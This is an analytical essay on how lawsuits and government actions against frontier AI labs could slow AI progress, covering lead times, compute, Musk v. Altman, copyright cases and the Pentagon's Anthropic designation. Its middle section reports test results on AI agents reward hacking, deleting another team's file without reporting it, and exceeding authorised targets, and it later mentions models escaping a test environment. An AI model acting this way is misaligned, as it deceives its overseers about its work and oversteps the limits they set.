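Suppose two labs release equally capable models two months apart. If the leader kept its model private for three months before release and the follower for one, the leader was four months ahead, twice the gap between the releases.

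Raschka measures Ergo's lag from the release of Fable 5 in June and gets about six months. If Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, was already as capable, the lag was seven or eight months.

Public release dates can also overstate a lead. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September, two weeks before its public release. Counting from that date, Google was four weeks behind Fable 5.1 instead of six, unless Anthropic had also held its model back. But public dates probably understate leads more often, because the first lab to reach a dangerous ability has the most reason to test it at length and can use the model for its own research while it waits. An open-weight developer matching a level already on sale has less reason to delay.

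A setback to a lab could also deprive the field of that lab's unreleased models. The loss might not be permanent, because a trained model is a set of files. A buyer that acquired the files along with the company could run the model almost immediately, while a rival starting from its own work would still have to make up the lab's whole lead.

### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose the leader is four months ahead and disappears. The table shows how many months the frontier would then be behind where the leader would have been, depending on what the second lab does.

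| Months since the leader disappeared | Second lab speeds up by 10 percent | Second lab keeps the leader's pace | Second lab slows by 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 40 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

If the second lab's pace doesn't change, AI development stays permanently four months behind where it would have been. If the lab speeds up by 10 percent, it recovers a tenth of a month every month and eliminates the delay after 40 months. If it slows by 10 percent, the delay grows to six months after 20 months. The size of the lead matters most in the first year, but the rivals' response soon matters more after that. With a lead of two months, which is closer to what the indices show, a 10 percent speed-up would eliminate the delay in 20 months.

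Gan assumes that a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast, which means it needs 21 percent more to go 10 percent faster. If one of three equal labs closed, each of the other two could get up to 50 percent more research compute. With the full 50 percent, each would work about 22 percent faster and make up the four-month delay in 18 months. If only half of the closed lab's research chips reached them, they would work 12 percent faster and take 34 months to make it up.

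But the second lab might have been learning from the leader. If half its progress came from the leader, the initial four months would become about five and a half under Gan's formula for two countries.

A court case may also hit a lab that isn't in front. Suppose each of three labs is equally likely to reach some ability at any point in a six-month window. On average, the first gets there after 1.5 months. With two labs, the average is 2 months, so losing one at random delays the ability by half a month. The delay is short because the lost lab would have been first only one time in three. Losing one of the remaining two would add a full month.

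### Where the chips, customers, staff and money would go

Labs rent much of their compute, so if one shut down, many of the chips it used would return to their owners. Akimitsu scores the market for the cloud platforms that host most large training runs at 1,410 on the concentration index, about the same as a market of seven equal firms. A rival could therefore approach several companies. The owners would want a new tenant quickly, because they paid most of the cost of the data centre when they built it and would rather rent it cheaply than leave it idle.

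Capacity has already passed between AI companies in this way. SpaceXAI, which built Colossus for its own models, now rents capacity there to Anthropic. In early 2025 Microsoft gave up data-centre leases in the United States and Europe, and analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. But both companies chose to give up the capacity. A lab fighting a lawsuit might keep its chips for years, and a bankrupt lab's creditors could argue over its contracts for months. Some chips also need software that a new tenant would have to write or adapt.

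Even if nobody could use the closed lab's chips, new ones would soon replace the lost capacity. Additions to the world's AI computing capacity double every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If the lab held a fifth of all capacity, and total capacity also doubled every nine months, everyone else's capacity would reach the old total in about three months. The field's compute would stay about three months behind where it would otherwise have been, but it would grow at the same rate as before.

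Most of the replacement would probably happen in the United States, which has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, compared with about 10 percent for China. A Chinese lab can stay close behind the most advanced models with that share, but would have more trouble taking over the leader's customers and research.

Customers can switch AI companies faster than computing capacity can shift to serve them. A company that reaches its models through a service such as OpenRouter can switch in minutes, though one that has built tools around a single model may need weeks of testing. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity, and it stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later (Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). Moonshot planned to release the model's weights within days, which would let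 other companies serve the customers it lacked the capacity to serve.

A rival that keeps its models closed can't so easily pass excess demand to other companies. If Anthropic shut down, OpenAI and Google might gain its customers within days but its chips only months later. Until then, they would have to turn customers away, raise prices or take chips from research. Progress at the frontier could therefore slow at first and speed up later, and someone who judged the effect after three months might get its direction wrong.

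Researchers could find new jobs within weeks, as they have after quarrels among a lab's leaders. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. Researchers can take their general knowledge, but not the old lab's code, data or trained models, so they might need months to become as productive as before.

Investors cannot easily move their money from a failing lab to its rivals. A shareholder can sell within seconds, but the buyer spends what the seller receives, so the sale creates no new money for rivals. The lab has already spent some of what it raised, and any cash left belongs to the company and its creditors. Rivals can attract only money that investors have not yet committed, usually through a funding round or share sale that takes weeks or months. Some investors would be keener to back the remaining labs, while others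 would want to know whether the same thing could happen to those labs.

### Who would lead instead

Even if another lab reached the same point on the same day, its model might behave differently. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published results on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one case, an agent meant to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

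| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 percent |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 percent |

The figure for Neon is from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the others are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among those that cheated most. If either OpenAI or Anthropic failed, the other would probably lead, and both did well on this test. If both failed, Google would be next, and Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. InternetUA also describes August research from Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training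 later misbehaved in more serious ways.

But these rates reflect particular models more than the companies that make them. Google's two models differ from each other far more than Neon differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI designed a test after its models broke into other companies' systems in July. On that test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time when run without its production safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the newer model's rate as zero.

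Which lab looks safer can also change within months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The two Anthropic models cheated in 7.8 and 9.1 percent of attempts, and the three OpenAI models in 11.4 to 14.1 percent (茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*). By December, OpenAI had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's test. The two tests are too different to show how much each lab improved, but anyone who had chosen a preferred successor in July would have had reason to reconsider.

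OpenAI's low score is also open to doubt. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) warns that users have to worry about reward hacking with GPT-6.2 Astra, and finds the model very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. A model with that skill might do better on a safety test than in ordinary work.

An open-weight successor would bring a different risk, because its developer couldn't withdraw it or restrict who uses its most dangerous abilities, the way OpenAI restricts access to GPT-6 Astra's. In an Epoch AI experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 used published security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

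A lab's closure could also make its rivals' models less safe by ending research they would have used. In one of Grace's models, a player's safety work is half as useful to its opponent as to itself, and the opponent spends nothing on safety. With the values Grace chose, the player does best by putting everything into safety and giving up any chance of winning, because making its opponent safer is worth more to it than winning. If a court closed a lab like that, the next advance might come just as soon, but the company that made it would know less about how to control it.

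## What can a lawsuit do to an AI company?

A court usually orders the losing side to pay money, and sometimes to start, stop or undo something. It rarely closes a company. An order slows a company's AI research only if it affects the compute, staff or money used for that research, and only once the company can no longer postpone the order.

### What a court can order

Damages are the most common remedy. They compensate the winner for a loss, and a court may also make the loser hand over wrongful profits. A lab that pays has less to spend on chips, but it can raise more money if investors still expect it to earn far more later. A fixed sum therefore causes a one-time delay at most, unless it is so large that investors stop funding the company.

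An injunction can do more damage because a judge can forbid an activity outright. A preliminary injunction keeps things as they are until the trial, and a permanent one follows the trial. Since a 2006 Supreme Court case involving eBay, a plaintiff who wants a permanent injunction has had to show four things:

- The plaintiff has suffered an irreparable injury.
- Money would not make up for it.
- The order is fair, given the hardship to each side.
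- The order would not harm the public interest.

On the last point, a lab could argue that stopping it would help foreign competitors. Judges also try to tailor an order to the violation. If a lab broke the law by downloading pirated books, a judge would probably forbid the downloading but leave the lab free to train on other material. Labs can ask for injunctions too, as Anthropic did in its case against the Pentagon.

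Copyright law also allows a judge to order the destruction of infringing copies, though lawyers dispute whether a trained model is a copy of the books it learned from. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection agency, made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

How much an order to destroy a model would hurt an AI company depends a lot on the model's age. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, and copyright cases take years. By the time a plaintiff wins, few customers may still use the model named in the complaint. An order that also covered every later model built with its help would be far more serious, because labs use their models to write training data for newer ones and check their work.

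Courts can also change a company's structure or remove its officers, mostly in cases about charities, fraud or monopoly. Such an order changes who makes the decisions and what investors can own, but leaves the company's chips and researchers in place.

A company that loses can usually ask the court to suspend the order while it appeals, though for a money judgment it normally has to post a bond. If a plaintiff sues the leading lab, wins after two and a half years and then waits another year for the appeal, the defendant may no longer be the leader when the order takes effect, because leads in AI last about two months. The defendant will also have had more than three years to find other data, raise money or reorganise. A preliminary injunction is the remedy most likely to catch a lab unprepared, and Elon Musk tried to get one against OpenAI.

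### Musk v. Altman

Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left its board in 2018, after the other founders rejected his proposal to take control. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI in a California state court, and that August filed a new case in federal court.

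Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust, which is a duty to use a gift for the charitable purpose for which it was given. He also accused the two men of unjustly enriching themselves. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a non-profit forever, and that Musk had sued because he could not control the company.

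The dispute was about OpenAI's corporate structure, which had changed twice. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, explain that in 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary whose investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit. Microsoft eventually invested more than $13 billion. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of it, Microsoft holds 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold 47 percent.

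Musk had asked for a preliminary injunction in November 2024 to block that second change. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 but offered an early trial. She called the question of whether a charitable trust existed a "toss-up". If one did exist, she wrote, the balance of fairness would favour Musk, and preventing a breach would be in the public interest.

In online forums, people worried about AI safety disagreed over what the judge's remarks meant. Optimists thought she was signalling that OpenAI's conversion was probably unlawful and that a plaintiff with a clearer right to sue could stop it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states' chief legal officers, had that right. Sceptics pointed out that each of her favourable remarks was conditional. If OpenAI had promised Musk never to convert, there was little unfairness in holding it to that promise until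 the trial, but this reasoning gave no grounds for blocking the conversion without such a promise.

They also disagreed about what the judge would do if Musk won at trial. Some thought she would be reluctant to cripple OpenAI, because an order that let Google, Meta or a foreign developer take OpenAI's place would be hard to justify under the public-interest test. American courts had broken up giant companies before, including Standard Oil in 1911 and the Bell telephone system under a 1982 settlement, but those were near-monopolies and splitting them was an obvious remedy. Others answered that OpenAI had not proved it needed to convert, since it had reached the frontier under its old structure, and that companies often exaggerate the harm a rule would do them.

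The best evidence for OpenAI on this point came from its investors. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if the company did not convert within two years. These investors were not trying to win a lawsuit, so their terms are a better guide to what they wanted than OpenAI's arguments in court. But the terms show only that these investors wanted a conversion, and others might have accepted less.

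The attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year before it reorganised, rather than going to court. That left Musk to challenge the company in court, and one participant in the forum debate had already pointed out that his position was weak because he had waited while other people invested.

Musk lost because he sued too late. Nine jurors reached that verdict on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation. The cut-off for the first claim was 5 August 2021, according to The American Bazaar, exactly three years before he filed the federal suit. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, saying a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

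Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The jurors answered questions only about timing (The Decoder, 2026), so no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. Murray and Andhov expect the appeal to depend on a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable plaintiff should have noticed that OpenAI had changed. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026. Even if Musk wins the appeal, the likely result is another trial, so it would be years more before any order could affect OpenAI.

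### What losing would have cost OpenAI

Musk wanted roughly $150 billion returned to the non-profit and the conversion reversed, according to *Musk's Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI's Struggles* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Other outlets put the sum at $130 billion or $134 billion. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed. None of this would have barred OpenAI from training a model, so any effect on research would have been indirect.

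Paying $150 billion would alone have hurt OpenAI badly. That amount was 18 percent of the company's $852 billion valuation at the time of the trial, and more than the $130 billion in cash it reportedly held six months later. It equals more than three years of OpenAI's cash use at the 2026 rate. Microsoft was also a defendant and might have had to pay part of it.

If the court had let OpenAI pay in new shares, very little would have changed inside the lab. Shares worth $150 billion would have raised the foundation's stake from 26 to about 39 percent, assuming the company kept its value. Other shareholders would have owned a smaller part of OpenAI, but the company would have had as much cash as before. The effect of a cash payment would have depended largely on how the foundation used the money. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and it could have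 invested the money back in OpenAI, spent it on safety research or funded something else.

Reversing the conversion would probably have done more lasting harm than the payment. OpenAI built ChatGPT under the earlier structure, so research could have continued, but raising money would have become harder just as the company needed far more of it. Futurism reported during the trial that OpenAI planned to spend $600 billion on infrastructure over four years. This works out to $150 billion a year, three times its annualised revenue at the end of November. OpenAI could not have paid for the plan from sales, and investors would have hesitated to buy shares while a judge was deciding what the existing ones were worth.

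The effect would have been gradual, though. OpenAI could have kept paying its researchers and renting chips until its cash ran out, and an appeal would have given it time to offer investors a new arrangement. The most likely result was a smaller OpenAI a year or two later.

Removing Altman and Brockman is the hardest of these orders to assess. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, pressure from employees and Microsoft brought him back within five days, but such pressure could not have reversed a court order. The research leaders would still have kept their jobs unless they chose to leave, and new executives might have wanted to develop AI faster or slower.

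### A shock to the sector, or little lasting effect

Many observers expected a Musk victory to do damage far beyond OpenAI. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Ostrovsky that it would have been "catastrophic" for the company and "sent shockwaves through the global economy". Murray and Andhov wrote that a loss could have "neutered" OpenAI. According to Futurism, most of the industry's largest companies have multibillion-dollar contracts with OpenAI, so its fall could have pulled down others and burst what many investors already suspected was a bubble.

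Carl Tobias, a law professor at the University of Richmond, said after the verdict that AI would probably continue "even if it isn't OpenAI", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). He was talking about the damage the trial had done to reputations, which is much less serious than losing $150 billion.

Both forecasts could be correct, because share prices can crash and suppliers can fail while the best researchers go on improving models. Each leading lab recently moved the public frontier forward by only one to three months while it led, so OpenAI's disappearance alone would have delayed progress by about that much. A loss in court would have caused a much longer delay only if it had also cut off money for Anthropic and Google.

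In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's sales stalled and it missed its fundraising target, yet in November Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares. This is only weak evidence that a legal setback to OpenAI would not hurt its rivals' fundraising. A court order reversing OpenAI's structure would have alarmed investors more than a bad quarter, and it might also have raised questions about Anthropic's unusual structure.

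The trial also showed that a rival can depend on the company it wants to weaken. Musk testified that xAI had "partly" trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. xAI's Grok was about five months behind OpenAI's best model at the time. If OpenAI had slowed down, xAI would have had less advanced models to learn from. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Ostrovsky it would be "pretty surprising" if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind trained that way, so this dependence probably matters less at the frontier.

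### Copyright and the price of training data

Copyright suits bear more directly on research than Musk's did, because they concern the material that labs train on. The labs' main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Of the four factors judges weigh, the two that matter most in AI cases are whether the copier used the work for a new purpose (called transformative use) and whether the copying hurts the market for the original.

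| Defendant | Decision | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June 2025: training was fair use, but building a library of pirated books was not | Training was highly transformative, but Anthropic had taken books it could have bought |
| Meta | June 2025: training was fair use in this case | The authors had little evidence that it hurt their sales |
| ROSS Intelligence | September 2026: not fair use | ROSS copied a rival's material to build a competing product |

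In June 2025, two judges in the same San Francisco court disagreed about the harm AI training does to authors. The judge in Anthropic's case compared the authors' complaint to objecting to schools teaching children to write because the children might later write competing books. The judge in Meta's case rejected that comparison because a model can produce enormous numbers of competing works. He thought training without permission would often be illegal, and that authors with better evidence could win.

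The piracy ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over damages. American law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and the settlement covered nearly half a million books. The theoretical maximum was therefore more than $70 billion, while Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models.

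When Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, that was more than it had earned in half a year. But a fixed penalty can quickly become small for a growing company. The settlement is less than 2 percent of the roughly $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its share offering in November 2026, and in the third quarter of that year the company took in $1.5 billion about every eight days. There is also no sign that the settlement slowed research, since the acceleration METR found at Anthropic dates from October 2025.

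The rulings also left labs an easy way to keep training on books, which is to buy copies. Half a million books at $20 each would cost $10 million, a tiny fraction of what a lab spends on compute. If courts also required each author's permission, the price could rise a lot, and some authors would refuse. Labs would then rely more on licensed material and on text that models generate. Training on less text could make models worse at some things, but the labs would have had years to prepare.

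Plaintiffs are still bringing new cases. Two publishers and a group of authors sued the companies behind Grok over books they say were pirated, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. Older cases can end without resolving any legal question about training. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit that programmers first filed in November 2022, alleging that OpenAI and Microsoft had taken their code from GitHub, a site where developers store and share software. The judges ruled that the programmers had not made clear enough that they were challenging the use of their code as AI input (Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*).

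### ROSS Intelligence and AI legal search

A lawsuit can end an AI company's product if the company can't afford to fight the case, as happened to ROSS Intelligence. ROSS sold an AI search engine that found court opinions in answer to lawyers' questions. In 2020 Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued ROSS, accusing it of training the engine on thousands of Westlaw headnotes, the short summaries of points of law in each opinion. ROSS shut down its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the case, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

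A federal judge rejected ROSS's fair-use defence years later, in 2025. The Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, agreed on 29 September 2026, becoming the first American appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. The judges treated the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*).

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. A one-sentence statement of a legal rule may leave little room for original phrasing, so critics doubt that anyone should own it. ROSS's engine directed lawyers to existing opinions and, unlike generative AI, did not write new text. A lab that trains a chatbot on novels can therefore argue that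 its use is much more transformative.

Lawyers could still get AI legal search after ROSS shut down, partly from Thomson Reuters, the company that had sued it. In 2023 Thomson Reuters paid $650 million for Casetext, whose assistant for lawyers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and LexisNexis, which runs a rival database, launched its own generative AI product. When Thomson Reuters won the appeal, it spoke of the intellectual property behind its own "AI solutions".

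The ROSS example supports the view that a technology can outlive a company, but it is weaker evidence about the pace of development. Lawyers waited about two years for the new products, which were made possible by large language models rather than by a competitor continuing ROSS's work. Nobody knows what ROSS would have built in the meantime. The example also applies less well to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are in no danger of closing because of legal bills.

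### Suits over harm to users

Eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the eight complaints, which share long identical passages because the states coordinated and used the same outside lawyers. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

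Private plaintiffs are suing as well. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, and its co-counsel filed four more cases on the same day, in addition to a dozen earlier ones. A proposed class action over children's data was filed the day before.

OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". The states suing OpenAI are using a strategy that won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That sum equals about eight days of OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026. Even if each of the nine states won that much, the total would equal about ten weeks of cash burn. The coalition is much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, although more states could join.

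Orders to change OpenAI's behaviour could matter more than the money. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) reports that the states want strong safeguards. Most of their allegations concern the product or how OpenAI advertises it. A court could require better age checks, honest safety claims, parental consent for data collection, or a chatbot that flatters users less and does not imitate human emotion. OpenAI could make those changes while its researchers kept training the next model, because most of the engineers involved would be working on the product. It might lose some revenue if people used ChatGPT less.

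Two of the claims bear more directly on research. Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, and the states cite OpenAI's own admissions about the July break-ins, when its models escaped a test environment. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) put this part of the case in its headline. Labs train agents by letting them act in test environments, so limits on testing could slow training. OpenAI has already accepted some limits, including automated monitoring of its higher-risk training and tests. If a court ordered only what the company already does, research would slow no further, but OpenAI could no longer relax those checks if it fell behind. A stricter order could slow its progress for years. Iowa would first have to persuade a judge that a state court can control tests run outside Iowa.

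The other claim is about children's data. OpenAI could fairly easily leave children's conversations out of future training, but removing their influence from an existing model is much harder because training spreads what a model learns across billions of parameters. If a judge insisted on complete removal, OpenAI might have to retrain the model. But it replaces its models so quickly that it could probably comply by leaving the data out of the next one and retiring the old one early.

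The states also accuse OpenAI of hurrying from one release to the next without enough testing. If OpenAI expected to pay a large sum whenever an undertested model hurt someone, it would have a reason to wait before each release, as drug companies do. The public would get the most advanced models later, but OpenAI could still use each finished model in its own research during the wait.

### When rivals sue each other

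Companies can also use lawsuits to compete with each other. In August 2025, Musk's X Corp and xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas for billions of dollars in damages. They argued that Apple had shut out other chatbots by building only ChatGPT into the iPhone's AI features (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025)). The judge originally set the trial for October 2026 (MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements* (2025)). It is now expected in March 2027, with OpenAI the only remaining defendant. Musk's companies moved to drop their claims against Apple in September without giving a reason, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026).

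If OpenAI lost, the court might award damages or stop it from enforcing exclusive deals. More iPhone owners might then use Grok or Claude. That would move revenue from one lab to another and could increase competition among the leading labs. Customers have also sued over an alleged agreement among labs to slow AI, and that suit could discourage labs from cooperating.

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, accusing OpenAI, io Products (a hardware start-up OpenAI had bought) and two former Apple employees of taking trade secrets to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices (Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*). An injunction in that case could delay a device with little effect on the models that run on it.

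Trade-secret cases about the models themselves could do more to slow replacement. Researchers can usually move to a rival, but their old employer can sue if they take confidential code or methods with them. xAI sued OpenAI over former employees, including the engineer Xuechen Li. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take xAI's secrets (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026)). She dismissed the case without letting xAI amend its complaint again, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information (Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*).

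If hiring a rival's researcher were enough to expose a lab to such a suit, companies would hire more cautiously and might keep new staff away from similar work for months. Lin's decision makes that less likely. If a lab lost its researchers after a setback, it would have trouble stopping rivals from using the researchers' skills, as long as the researchers left its files behind.

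## What happens when a government acts against one company?

A lawsuit usually gives a lab years to prepare, but a government can act within days. In 2026 the American government acted that quickly against Anthropic twice. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company lost military customers as a result. In June a Commerce Department order took its two newest models off the market for almost three weeks. Neither action stopped the company from training new models.

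### The quarrel over military uses

Anthropic describes itself as the first frontier company to put models on the government's classified networks, where they have run since June 2024. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

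In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept that wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the court's opinion.

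The Pentagon did not want a supplier deciding which lawful missions its software would support. It had some reason to worry about reliability, since Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked requests from government users. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. None of these objections was about how fast Anthropic was developing AI. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude, and Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government.

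Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it by email the next day. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

The label bars the military from using Claude and contractors from using it for Pentagon work. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the label restricts nothing else, so an aircraft manufacturer with a Pentagon contract could still use Claude to design airliners. If he is right, the great majority of Anthropic's customers could keep using Claude as before.

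### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, describes this split. Anthropic filed both challenges on 9 March. The one over the older procurement law went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could hear the other, which concerned a 2018 law on supply-chain security.

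On 26 March, Lin issued an injunction that stopped the government from enforcing a wider ban on Anthropic's technology while the case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they thought the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" did not justify managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) also reported that the court promised a quick review.

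On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation in her case was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after applying the label, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. The Pentagon probably would not have done that if it feared the company might sabotage its software.

A week later, on 3 September, the Pentagon official Emil Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The second designation was still in force and Lin had no power over it, so the announcement did not defy the court.

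The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it in order to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that these are hostile acts, and that openly enforcing a contract is not. The majority read "manipulate" as meaning only to control skilfully, and "deny" as declining to allow. They wrote that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it had campaigned for AI regulation.

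Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion, and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading fits the list better, because every other item on it involves harm or stealth. The majority's reading has a practical argument behind it, because a commander whose software stops working faces the same problem whatever the supplier intended. But that reading would allow the Pentagon to exclude almost any supplier that can enforce a limit on how the military uses its product.

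On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. News outlets had reported no decision by early December. The military ban therefore remains in force, although Anthropic has won one of its two cases.

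### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The Pentagon was determined to leave Anthropic but needed more than six months to do it. By mid-June it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune (2026). The 180-day limit ran out on 2 September. That month, the department's chief technology officer said about 90 percent of its classified work had moved and expected to finish by the end of September, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

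The Pentagon could not switch as fast as an OpenRouter customer, because it had to put new models onto classified networks while it was fighting a war. If a lab closed suddenly, the customers that had integrated its models most deeply might therefore have no working replacement for months, even though rivals had equally good models.

The Pentagon gave the work to several companies. OpenAI announced an agreement covering classified networks on the night of 27 February, within hours of Anthropic's deadline, and said that its terms also ruled out domestic mass surveillance. In June the Pentagon announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" and would offer its forces a range of systems. Anthropic's rivals gained prestige and government experience, but probably little money by their standards. OpenAI's sales still stalled that autumn, and a $200 million contract would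 have been 0.4 percent of its annualised revenue even if the Pentagon had paid it all in one year.

### What the label cost Anthropic

The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic too, worth about four days' revenue at the company's first-quarter rate and little more than one day's by the third quarter. Anthropic feared that other agencies and nervous businesses would leave as well, and told the courts it could lose billions of dollars. But the company grew very quickly while the case went on.

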